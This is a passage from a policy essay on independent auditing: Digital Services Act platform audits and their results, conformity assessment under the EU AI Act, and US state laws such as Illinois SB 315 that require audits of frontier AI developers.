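If the auditor finds that the cap on dieting videos doesn't meet Article 35, the company has a month to write an implementation report on what it will do about the auditor's recommendations. It may reject them, but it must then justify the decision and propose another way to comply. The audit report becomes public within three months of the audit's completion, so a batch of reports appears each year in late November.

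The Commission can demand information, open an investigation, issue preliminary findings, and finally fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover or accept a binding promise to change. It may take an audit into account, but a negative audit opinion does not automatically lead to any of these steps. A negative opinion does oblige the company to answer the auditor publicly and in writing.

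### Why the algorithms fall within the audit

Several of the Act's duties concern software, and an auditor can't assess compliance with them without examining how that software behaves. The risk assessment must cover risks that stem from a service's "algorithmic systems". Articles 27 and 38 require a company to disclose the main factors behind its recommendations and to offer a version that does not rely on profiling the user. Other articles ban ads targeted using sensitive data, such as health or political opinions, and ads that profile minors. Companies must also tell users when the decision to remove a post was automated, and the largest must publish how accurate their automated moderation is.

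Holznagel also notes in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that the legal texts require auditors to have the technical competence to audit algorithms, and companies to give them the data to do it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the rules for conducting the audits, also requires substantive analysis of algorithmic systems, and tests wherever the auditor still has reasonable doubts.

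### What the auditors concluded

Nineteen services published audits in the first round, in late 2024. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that all of them except Wikipedia received negative conclusions. The second round, a year later, covered 23 services. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two rounds:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
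|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Overall opinion positive | 5% | 4% |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 11% | 4% |
| No overall opinion | none | 9% |
| Single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |
| Single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |

In 2025, auditors gave 19 services a negative overall opinion. Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive opinion and Snapchat a positive one with comments, while the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion on either. Two more services, Temu and XNXX, were due to have a first audit but had not published one by December 2025.

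The share of negative opinions on single obligations nearly halved, from 11% to 6%, but the overall results barely changed because one failure is enough to make the overall opinion negative. Most platforms are subject to about 70 obligations. Such a platform would fail about eight of them at the 11% rate and about four at the 6% rate, so its overall opinion would be negative in both years. If failures were random, a platform with 70 obligations and a 6% failure rate would have no failures only about 1% of the time (0.94^70 ≈ 0.013). The rate would have to drop to about 1% for an even chance of no failures. In practice, failures are concentrated in some companies, which is how Snapchat and Stripchat avoided them.

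The overall opinion is therefore a very poor measure of how well a service complies, and the figures for individual obligations deserve more attention. The fall in these figures has at least three possible explanations.

Companies may have complied better. Negative opinions on the public archives of advertisements fell from roughly 63% to 19%, and an auditor could hardly pass an archive that had stayed empty. Negative opinions on manipulative interface design fell from about 26% to 5%. But they rose from 15% to 43% on the Act's requirement that services promptly tell people what they decided about content those people reported, and how to contest the decision. For moderation in general, KPMG found limited evidence that the companies' fixes would last.

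Companies may also have produced better paperwork. For the rules on recommender systems, the rate of negative audit conclusions fell from between 13% and 25%, depending on the rule, to zero. KPMG attributes the first year's failures to insufficient controls, the internal checks and records that show a company follows a rule. A company can fix that by writing a procedure and keeping a log, without changing which videos its system recommends.

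The last possibility is that auditors declined to give opinions they would previously have given. KPMG's shares for single obligations add up to 100% in each year without any disclaimers, so they leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. X is the clearest case. Zornetta's table gives it nine negative conclusions in 2024, and under a new auditor in 2025 it had none. Those nine were less than 1% of the roughly 1,200 first-round conclusions, so X's change can explain only a small part of the five-point fall. Disclaimers for other companies may also have contributed to the fall.

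The starting level is uncertain. Zornetta sorts the same 19 reports with a category for partial compliance, and her table contains only 39 negative conclusions, or about 3%, against KPMG's 11%. Eleven of the 19 services in her table have no negative conclusions, whereas Compact reports that Wikipedia is the only one without any. KPMG's figure of 84% is also hard to reconcile with Compact, because if 18 of 19 services had a negative conclusion, the one-failure rule should have given 95% of services a negative overall result. The direction of KPMG's trend is more reliable than its level, provided the firm sorted both years in the same way. KPMG also audits some of these platforms, so it is partly describing its own work.

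Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions in 2024 to the highest share of negative conclusions of any service in 2025. Part of the increase comes from how the conclusions were counted. Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion per article of the law, and KPMG applied that opinion to every obligation within the article.

The annual risk assessment is the duty closest to the Act's purpose, and most services did not get a fully positive opinion on it in 2025. Auditors gave 32% of services a positive opinion, 45% a positive opinion with comments and 5% a negative one. They reached no conclusion on the remaining 18%.

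The third round started to appear in late November 2026, and some services had yet to publish when *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed it on December 1. Most companies now measure their protection of children against guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. Pornhub again refused to verify every visitor's age, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

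Here an auditor disagreed with a company about what the law requires, which was rare in the first round. The guidelines probably made this easier by giving FTI something firmer than its own opinion to cite. They are not binding, but Compact notes that under them a user's own statement of age is no longer enough. The repeat failure also illustrates how little an audit can force a company to do, since Pornhub had read the same objection a year earlier and kept its position.

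### How auditors test an algorithm

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors checked rules that depend on algorithms in the first-round reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements. Its methods come from financial auditing: inspecting documents or code, watching a procedure, questioning staff, asking third parties for confirmation, and repeating a procedure to see whether it works.

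These methods suit a system that stays the same until somebody changes it. If a company's payment system requires two signatures in March, it will normally still require them in June. A recommender keeps learning from new data, and its owner constantly runs experiments on it, so a test in March may reveal little about June. KPMG's auditors had this problem with TikTok, reporting that they couldn't establish whether users' settings had changed the recommendations properly throughout the audit period.

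The auditors also chose quite different tests for the same rule:

| Rule | YouTube (auditor: EY) | Facebook and Instagram (auditor: EY) | TikTok (auditor: KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how the recommender works | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach | Could not confirm that the settings worked throughout the period |
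| No profiling of minors for ads | Reported a check on how YouTube separates minors from adults, without accuracy figures | Accepted the age that users state (Meta shows minors no ads) | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors |
| No ad targeting by sensitive data | Checked that advertisers can't select such categories | Pointed to a contract that makes others responsible for the data | Tested whether the system blocks ads with forbidden keywords |

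EY audited both YouTube and Meta's two services, so the differences between the first two columns come from a single firm. These differences affect the result. Under the test that EY accepted for Meta, a 13-year-old who claims to be 20 counts as an adult, so Meta could pass while showing that child targeted ads. Solarova and colleagues also noticed that the auditor who admitted the limits of its evidence reached less favourable conclusions, while vaguer claims elsewhere accompanied positive ones. Four reports can only hint at a pattern, but if it is real, it would discourage auditors from admitting the limits of their evidence.

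Solarova and colleagues want official auditors to use the researchers' method of testing platforms from outside with automated accounts. In their example, the auditor sets up one group of accounts with stated ages of 14 to 17 and another with the same interests but stated ages of 18 to 25. Each account watches videos for up to an hour a day over 20 days, and the auditor counts how many ads match its interests. If the minors' accounts don't see significantly fewer such ads than the adults' accounts, the auditor concludes that the platform is profiling minors.

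That last step needs fixing, because a test with too few accounts would also find no significant difference and would fail a platform that had done nothing wrong. The researchers also concede that simulated users don't behave like real ones, that results are hard to replicate, and that the method can't examine a company's governance or record-keeping. They saw only the public versions of the audits, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests. Still, fake accounts would let an auditor observe what the algorithm does instead of relying on company documents that mostly describe what it is supposed to do.

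Holznagel, who read most of the first-round reports, thinks the problems begin earlier, with the audit criteria. To check whether Facebook suspends people who "frequently" post illegal content, an auditor has to decide what "frequently" means. EY's contract with Meta ruled that out by stating that EY would give no legal interpretations. Its report on Facebook copied the text of the law as the criterion and added Meta's own definition where there was one. Meta's threshold for "frequently" started at seven infringements in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. Holznagel finds this surprisingly lenient, but EY didn't question it. He argues that an auditor who adopts the company's definitions measures compliance with the company's reading of the law.

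The auditors have a reasonable defence, because the Commission's rules on audits deliberately set no benchmarks and large audit firms objected before the rules were final. According to Zornetta, the firms warned that leaving the criteria to auditors would make platforms harder to compare and could undermine auditors' independence. They were right about comparison. The Commission had promised that the reports would offer "a comparative basis for public scrutiny", but Zornetta found that differing periods and methods made it virtually impossible to compare platforms. Holznagel replies that the criterion is the Act itself, and that auditors who interpret it differently would help regulators and courts settle its meaning. That may be true over ten years of audits, but it does little to help a firm that has to sign and defend a conclusion this year.

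The audit firms added further disclaimers about recommender systems. EY's report on YouTube lists the inherent limitations of algorithms and then states that "we do not express an opinion, conclusion, nor any form of assurance" on their design, operation and monitoring. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar wording. The reports still give opinions on the articles of the law that concern recommenders, and a reader who sees "positive" beside one of these articles could easily believe that the auditors have vouched for the algorithm.

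Auditors did better when they could recalculate a number. Deloitte applied Zalando's own method to Zalando's internal data and got different figures from those the company had published. EY found that YouTube had sent 14% of its explanations for removing or restricting content to the Commission's public database later than YouTube's own four-day target. Deloitte couldn't check LinkedIn's figures at all, because the company had no record of the steps that produced them. Financial auditors know how to find faults like these, and they are worth finding because companies had published such statistics for a decade without anybody checking them.

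X reported 19,828 automated moderation actions for breaches of its terms of service, but it did not report using automation in any of its entries in the Commission's database. The auditor still passed X on the relevant reporting duty. According to Zornetta, this happened because auditors seldom compared one published source with another.

### X and its two auditors

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting, which reported in August 2024. The Commission had opened an investigation into X in December 2023, partly over its handling of systemic risks, but FTI still examined X's duties to manage those risks. It was the only auditor in the round to give a negative conclusion on any of these duties.

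FTI's objections were fairly basic. Albert reports that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommender, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X told FTI that it had assessed the data risks in a separate document, but did not produce it. FTI also criticised X for describing its policy "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" only as a safeguard. Under that policy, X leaves more borderline posts up but limits how far they spread, and FTI expected X to consider whether leaving them up also created a risk.

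FTI was less strict about researchers' access to public data, finding that X provided what the Act requires, although the Commission had reached the opposite preliminary view.

X then had a month to respond, and it declined to carry out the recommendations on systemic risk. Its reasons were that the Commission's investigation was still open, the scope of the duties was uncertain, and FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. The law lets a company reject advice if it proposes another way to comply. Albert says X simply ignored the recommendations, and he considers its reasons a weak excuse. The uncertainty was real, but it hardly explains why X couldn't show its auditor a document it said it had.

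For the second round, X replaced FTI with BDO, a large accounting firm. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The coalition advises auditors that in many cases they should give no conclusion on an obligation if the Commission is already investigating the company over it. BDO followed this advice, and its 2025 report on X has no negative conclusion on any single obligation. BDO still gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. EY, in the same situation with Facebook and Instagram, gave no overall opinion.

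Auditors already commonly withheld conclusions because of investigations in the first round. Zornetta counted 19 affected obligations at AliExpress, 14 each at Facebook and Instagram, and six at TikTok. These included the core duties on systemic risk at all four services.

The auditors say they can't be reasonably sure of the answer because the Commission may hold documents that they haven't seen and that could change it. Albert suspects they also fear liability if they clear a company and the Commission then finds a breach.

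Holznagel argues that the practice has no legal basis because Article 37 contains no exception for obligations under investigation. Companies could protect confidential information by blacking out passages in the public version. The companies had not withheld cooperation, since EY wrote that Meta had answered its requests fully, and no auditor claimed that a company was refusing to incriminate itself.

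The rules let an auditor reach no conclusion if it explains why, so the dispute is about whether an open investigation is a good enough explanation. Accepting it as a general rule seems too broad, because a regulator might hold unseen evidence about any company at any time, and FTI showed that an auditor can report what it found without waiting. The high standard of certainty gives auditors some reason to be cautious about a clean opinion, but much less reason to withhold a negative one, because documents in the Commission's files are unlikely to make up for a missing risk assessment. Albert wrote in late 2025 that the Commission had not yet addressed the question.

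The case also raises the problem of *audit capture*, in which an auditor's dependence on the company that pays it biases its judgement. The ten-year limit guards against an auditor and a company becoming too close, but it does not protect an auditor from losing a client after one critical report, a loss that every other audit firm can see.

Whether X left FTI for that reason is unknown. The Act doesn't require a company to keep its auditor, and other EU audit rules require rotation. Only two of the 19 services changed firms between the rounds. The other was AliExpress, which moved from KPMG to FTI, judging by the 2025 report that Zornetta cites. That would be an odd choice if AliExpress wanted a lenient auditor. The timing makes X's motive look suspicious. Whatever the motive, readers of the newer report can't tell from it whether X has fixed the faults that FTI found.

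### Whether the fines relied on audits

By early December 2026, the Commission had imposed fines of €870 million under the Act, according to *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026). AliExpress accounts for €550 million and X for €120 million, which leaves about €200 million for Temu.

The Commission fined X in December 2025 over transparency, including its archive of advertisements and its misleading verification badges. Albert writes that the Commission bases its decisions on its own legal findings, and that audits can add to the factual background. The investigation began months before any auditor had reported, which supports his view. When Albert wrote, the Commission had not yet decided the part of the case about systemic risk, where FTI's findings would be most useful.

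It is unclear whether the Commission used audits in its AliExpress and Temu cases. The published audits can't have helped much at first, because Temu had published none by the end of 2025 and AliExpress's first auditor had given no opinion on the 19 obligations under investigation. The Commission has mostly relied on its own questions. KPMG counted 58 formal requests for information up to January 2026, of which 15 led to investigations.

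On December 4, 2026, the Commission opened a six-week call for evidence for its evaluation of the whole Act, which it must complete by November 2027. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) lists the procedures the evaluation will examine, including the reporting of illegal content, complaints, out-of-court disputes and codes of conduct. The list does not include audits, but anyone may raise them in a response.

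### ChatGPT's first audit

The audits will soon extend to an AI chatbot. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large search engine. It added Reddit and Roblox as platforms the same day, bringing the total to 28 services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly ChatGPT users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold for designation, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). From about the start of January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce ChatGPT's systemic risks in the EU and hire an auditor to check that it has.

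As a search engine, ChatGPT will probably have fewer duties than a social network. In the first round, auditors found that 34 obligations applied to Google Search and 32 to Bing, compared with 64 to 87 for the platforms. Search engines don't have to send explanations of their moderation decisions to the Commission's database, for example. The duties on risk and audits apply to both search engines and platforms.

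For a chatbot, those risks lie largely in what the model writes. The teenager from the earlier example might ask ChatGPT for an extreme diet, and the auditor would have to judge whether OpenAI had seen that danger and done enough about it. Other companies have begun to describe such risks. Scott and Jahangir report that Google's 2026 assessments added the risks of people using AI when thinking about suicide or self-harm, and of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, and its owner can replace the model during an audit year. A test on a single day would therefore prove even less than it does for a recommender.

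The first 19 services came under the rules in August 2023 and published their audits about 15 months later. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's first audit would appear around spring 2028, some months after the Commission's evaluation is due.

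## Does the EU AI Act require an independent audit?

The EU's AI Act requires outside examiners to check some high-risk AI systems, but for most, only the company that makes the system has to check it. Facial recognition and AI in many medical devices will generally need an outside examiner, at least at first, while software that ranks job applicants, grades exams or scores people for credit will not. Companies don't have to do either check yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the requirements to December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

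Both kinds of check are forms of conformity assessment, which happens before a system is sold. The *provider* is responsible for it, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. The Act therefore puts the main burden on vendors, whereas New York's law puts it on employers. The provider has to show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy and security. Several of these requirements began as EU ethics guidelines in 2019. Separate rules cover the general-purpose models behind chatbots.

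### How a system becomes high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of what people use it for. Annex III of the Act lists such uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and justice. A provider can avoid this classification if its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. This exemption might cover software that only converts CVs to a common format, but not software that ranks applicants, because systems that profile people are never exempt.

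The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning, show it to the authorities on request and enter the system in an EU database. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that also postponed the Act's duties, the database entry will still name the exemption but will no longer summarise the provider's reasons, which gives outsiders less to challenge.

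The other high-risk category comes from product safety law. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires a third-party assessment. The 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component, so software that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts unless its failure would endanger someone.

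The condition about third parties makes the AI Act depend on product laws that legislators mostly wrote without AI in mind. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, found a gap in medical device law, which exempts most custom-made devices from outside assessment, including some in the highest risk class. Custom-made diagnostic software could therefore contribute to a fatal mistake and still fall outside the high-risk category. Its provider would then avoid both the outside assessment and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Jacobs and his co-authors work for the German Accreditation Body, which vets the organisations that carry out outside assessments, so they may be inclined to value such assessments highly. But the gap follows from the wording of the two laws, and the 2026 amendment does not close it.

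Vehicles and aircraft are in a separate part of Annex I, and the EU plans to write AI requirements into the laws on those products instead. The amendment moved machinery into the same group. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by August 2028.

### Who carries out the check

The Act contains two assessment procedures of its own. Under Annex VI, called internal control, the provider assesses its own system. Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses it. Products covered by their own product law follow the procedure in that law, along with parts of Annex VII.

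| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, education, credit and policing | The provider |
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric system without such standards, or whose provider has applied only part of them | A notified body |
| AI in an Annex I product such as a medical device | Usually a notified body, under the product law |

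The biometric category covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics, or infer their emotions. Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)*, an online copy of the list, excludes systems that only confirm that somebody is who they claim to be. A phone's face unlock is therefore not high-risk, but a camera network that looks for wanted people in a railway station is.

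Whether the camera network needs an outside examiner, called a notified body, depends on *harmonised standards*. These are European technical standards, and providers that follow them are presumed to comply with the law. According to *Article 43*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, the provider must use a notified body if no harmonised standard exists and the Commission has not issued a substitute, known as a common specification. The provider must also use one if it has followed only part of an existing standard. If the EU has published a standard with a restriction, the outside check covers the restricted part. For systems intended for the police or for immigration and asylum authorities, a public regulator replaces the notified body.

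Finishing the standards could reduce the number of independent audits. Until the standards exist, every provider of a high-risk biometric system needs an outside examiner, but afterwards a provider that follows them in full can assess itself. A self-assessment against a detailed standard is more useful than one against the Act's general wording, but nobody outside the company will have confirmed that it followed the standard.

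The EU lets providers assess most Annex III systems themselves. According to the Act's preamble, outside assessment was limited at first because professional certifiers had experience with product safety, whereas these systems pose different kinds of risk. The Commission can later require assessment by notified bodies for hiring, education and the other Annex III uses without a new law. Before it does, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

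### A CV-screening tool

Suppose a vendor wants to sell a supermarket chain a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The tool is high-risk because Annex III covers hiring.

The vendor first has to build the system to the Act's requirements. Among other things, the vendor must examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them. To do this, it may use sensitive data that EU law otherwise restricts, such as applicants' ethnicity, if no other data would do and it follows strict safeguards. This might avoid the missing data that weakened New York's audits, but only if the vendor can obtain the data. Like the 2019 guidelines, the Act sets no maximum gap between groups, so the vendor has to judge how large a gap is acceptable.

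Next comes the assessment. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* consists of three checks:

1. The vendor verifies that its *quality management system*, the set of written procedures by which it designs, tests and maintains its products, meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines its own technical documentation and decides whether the tool complies.
3. It verifies that the way it developed the tool, and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale, match the documentation.

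Annex VI doesn't specify who inside the company should carry out the three checks, so the engineers who built the tool could do them all. The vendor then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark, registers the tool in the EU database and starts selling it. The supermarket doesn't have to commission an audit either. It must use the tool as instructed, have somebody competent oversee it, and tell applicants that it is being used.

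The vendor has to repeat the assessment if it makes a *substantial modification*. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the tool's intended purpose. If the tool keeps learning from new applicants, the vendor can avoid a new assessment each time by describing the expected changes in advance. This is practical, since software may change every week, but it gives the vendor a reason to describe future changes broadly.

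Jacobs and colleagues see the lack of follow-up as a weakness of Annex VI. The vendor must keep monitoring its tool, but no outside party checks whether it does. A tool can become more biased over time if, for instance, it learns from the choices of managers who already favour its top-ranked applicants.

### A medical device with AI in it

Suppose a company sells software that analyzes photographs of moles and flags those that look cancerous for dermatologists. EU medical-device law puts software that informs a diagnosis in at least the second of its four risk classes, and a notified body must assess devices in that class or higher. The software is therefore also high-risk under the AI Act. The notified body checks whether it meets the AI Act's requirements as part of the medical-device procedure.

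According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the notified body assesses the company's quality management system and technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the data used to train and test the software. If the test photographs include too few people with dark skin, for example, the notified body can demand further tests, and if those are still unsatisfactory, it must run adequate tests itself. It can also inspect the trained model, including its parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves), but only after all other reasonable means have failed.

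If the software doesn't comply, the notified body refuses a certificate and the company can't lawfully sell it. If the training data caused the failure, the company has to retrain the software before applying again. If the software passes, the notified body carries out periodic audits. It can also visit the places where the company develops and tests the software, and may run more tests of its own.

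The 2026 amendment introduced those later audits. Under the original Act, only the rules on documentation and testing applied to AI in products, so under some product laws a notified body could approve an AI system without looking at how the company was run. Jacobs and colleagues thought this unsuitable for software that changes after sale or whose workings even its makers can't fully explain. The Commission's proposal for the amendment would have added the check on the company but removed the rules on testing the system, which Jacobs and colleagues warned would reverse the problem. The final text delays the outside check for products but makes it more thorough by requiring it to cover both the company and the system.

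However, the company chooses and pays the notified body, just as platforms choose and pay their auditors. Annex VII requires applicants to declare that they haven't filed the same application with another notified body, which makes it harder to apply to several at once and keep the most lenient.

Some product laws also let a manufacturer skip the outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards. The amendment confirms that a manufacturer that adds AI to such a product keeps this option, but only if it also follows standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Some high-risk AI in toys or boats could therefore reach the market after a self-assessment.

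### What stands behind a self-assessment

The vendor of the CV tool assesses for itself whether the tool complies, but its technical documentation must be good enough for a regulator to judge this too, and it must keep that documentation for ten years. National *market surveillance authorities*, which regulate products already on sale, can demand the documentation and the data, test the tool, and order the vendor to fix it or take it off the market. Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For giving a regulator false or misleading information, the maximum is €7.5 million or 1%. For smaller companies the lower of the two figures is the limit, and the amendment extended this to somewhat larger ones.

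These powers make the self-assessment much more serious than the voluntary checklist of 2020, but they work only if a regulator checks. New York's department learned very little from complaints, and there is no obvious reason why a rejected applicant in Lyon would find it easier than one in New York to tell that a ranking tool was unfair. The EU database at least gives regulators a list of systems to start from, which New York's department never had.

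The Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, will supervise some systems. These include systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for products and some public uses, and AI within the very large platforms and search engines. If the CV tool's vendor had also developed the language model inside it, the AI Office would supervise the tool. The amendment allows the office to appoint independent auditors to help it monitor compliance. Auditors appointed by the regulator have less reason to please the company, so this could avoid audit capture, but the office may never use this power. For AI within the largest platforms, the European Parliament and Council intend regulators to look first at the yearly audits under the Digital Services Act.

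### Why late standards matter

The Act's requirements are general. The mole software must be appropriately accurate, but the Act doesn't specify how many cancers it may miss or how many photographs the company should test it on. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn such wording into procedures that an engineer can follow and an examiner can check. Companies may comply in another way, but then they have to show for themselves that it meets the requirements.

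By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for the Act appears to have been published, and it is unlikely to cover everything from data quality to cybersecurity. Where standards are missing, biometric providers must use notified bodies and some product manufacturers cannot assess themselves.

Notified bodies also need common methods. Without them, one might approve the mole software after reading the company's test results while another insisted on running its own trial, just as auditors of YouTube and TikTok chose different tests for the same rule. The draft standard prEN 18285 would set out the phases of an assessment, the evidence needed for each requirement, and the responsibilities of the provider and the examiner. VDE, a German electrical engineering association, expects it to help notified bodies reach consistent results.

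It is unclear how many notified bodies member states have designated under the Act so far. Each designation covers specific kinds of AI, which the body has to identify using codes that the amendment introduced. There are separate codes for categories such as remote biometric identification, image-processing software and generative AI.

To prevent a shortage of examiners, the amendment lets bodies that already assess products such as medical devices examine the AI in them, if their existing authorisation covered certain requirements, including independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. The preamble describes the arrangement as lasting 18 months, which would end it about six months before the duties for products begin in August 2028. The binding article sets only the application deadline, so it is unclear whether a body still awaiting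 a decision that August could continue examining AI. The arrangement does not cover biometric systems, which are the Annex III systems most likely to need outside examiners.

### The 2026 delay

The Parliament approved the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on June 16, 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states, approved it on June 29. The presidents of both signed it on July 8, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24. It took effect on July 27, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have begun.

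| | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in Annex I products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

The Commission had proposed the delay because the standards and guidance were late and many countries had not set up regulators or arrangements for conformity assessment. The Parliament and Council accepted these reasons and added that keeping the original date could increase costs significantly. Political pressure also contributed to the delay. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again.

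Critics call the delay a retreat, and the rule on older systems supports their view. A high-risk system already on sale when the duties begin doesn't have to comply until its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council say in the preamble that the exemption also covers later copies of the same model. If the vendor sells its CV tool to one customer in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to others for years without any conformity assessment. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the delay gives the vendor 16 more months to qualify for it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Software that vendors update often will probably lose the exemption sooner, though vendors have an incentive to call each change minor.

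Other critics complain that the amendment left excessive demands in place, and the main requirements for high-risk systems did survive almost intact. Small vendors may use a simpler documentation form and quality management system, but they must still manage risks, test their data, keep records and monitor the tool after sale. Manufacturers other than machinery makers must still comply with both the AI Act and the law covering their products, but the amendment requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where product rules that protect people equally well can replace the AI Act's requirements.

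The case for postponing the duties was reasonable by the summer of 2026, because without standards, providers of biometric systems would all have needed notified bodies at once, in countries that might not have had any. The case is much weaker for the CV tool. Its vendor needs no notified body and could have checked its data for bias without a European standard, as some vendors in New York already did.

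### The Act against the five features of an audit regime

The result depends on which procedure a system follows. The table assumes that the new dates have passed and that a notified body examines the camera network and the mole software.

| Feature | CV-screening tool | Camera network or mole software |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duty | Yes | Yes |
| Independent examiner | No | Yes, though the provider usually chooses and pays |
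| Stated criteria | Yes, but general until standards arrive | Yes, but general until standards arrive |
| Report to the public or a regulator | Partly: a database entry, and documents on request | Partly: regulators can obtain the findings, but the public can't read the full report |
| Consequence for failing | Yes: no lawful sale, and possible fines | Yes: no certificate, no lawful sale, and possible fines |

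The Act forbids the sale of the CV tool if it doesn't comply, but lets the vendor decide whether it does, as most vendors subject to these requirements may. New York's law, by contrast, requires an independent auditor but sets no pass mark.

The notified-body procedure has nearly all five features, and its main shortcoming is how little is made public. Under Annex VII, the provider receives the report of each periodic audit. A patient can find out that the mole software has a certificate but can't read the examiner's assessment of its training data. By contrast, anyone can read the main findings of TikTok's auditor.

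## Who checks the developers of the most capable AI models?

The companies that build the most capable AI models still mostly decide whether anyone checks their safety work, and who does it. Illinois will be the first US state to require an outside audit. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. California and New York require these companies to publish how they manage severe risks, but don't require outside verification.

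The Illinois auditor will examine the company more than any one product. The auditor will judge it largely against the company's own *safety framework*, a published account of how it will manage severe risks from its most capable models.

### From SB 1047 to SB 315

The audit duty first appeared in California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The bill also forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, so an auditor checking compliance would have had to consider the model's danger as well as the developer's documents. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

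California's next attempt, SB 53, was narrower and became law a year later. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state, but they do not have to pass an outside risk test before releasing a model or hire an auditor.

New York's RAISE Act lost an audit clause before enactment, for reasons that remain unclear. Legislators later amended the act to closely follow California's law, which had no audit requirement.

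| Bill | Outcome | Yearly outside audit | Time allowed for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Yes, from 2026 | 72 hours |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | Yes, from 2028 | 72 hours |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, finds that Illinois's SB 315 closely follows the definitions and structure of the other two states' laws, and lists the audit first among the bill's additions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a House bill from the same session, also included audits of large developers, along with child-protection plans for chatbot companies.

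The audit clause that survived in Illinois's SB 315 covers weaker duties than the one in SB 1047. SB 315 does not forbid developers from releasing a dangerous model, so its auditor has no such ban to check them against.

### What the Illinois auditor has to do

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers that exceed two thresholds. The developer must have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps), including later fine-tuning. The developer and its affiliates must also have had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Developers that exceed only the first threshold must still publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents.

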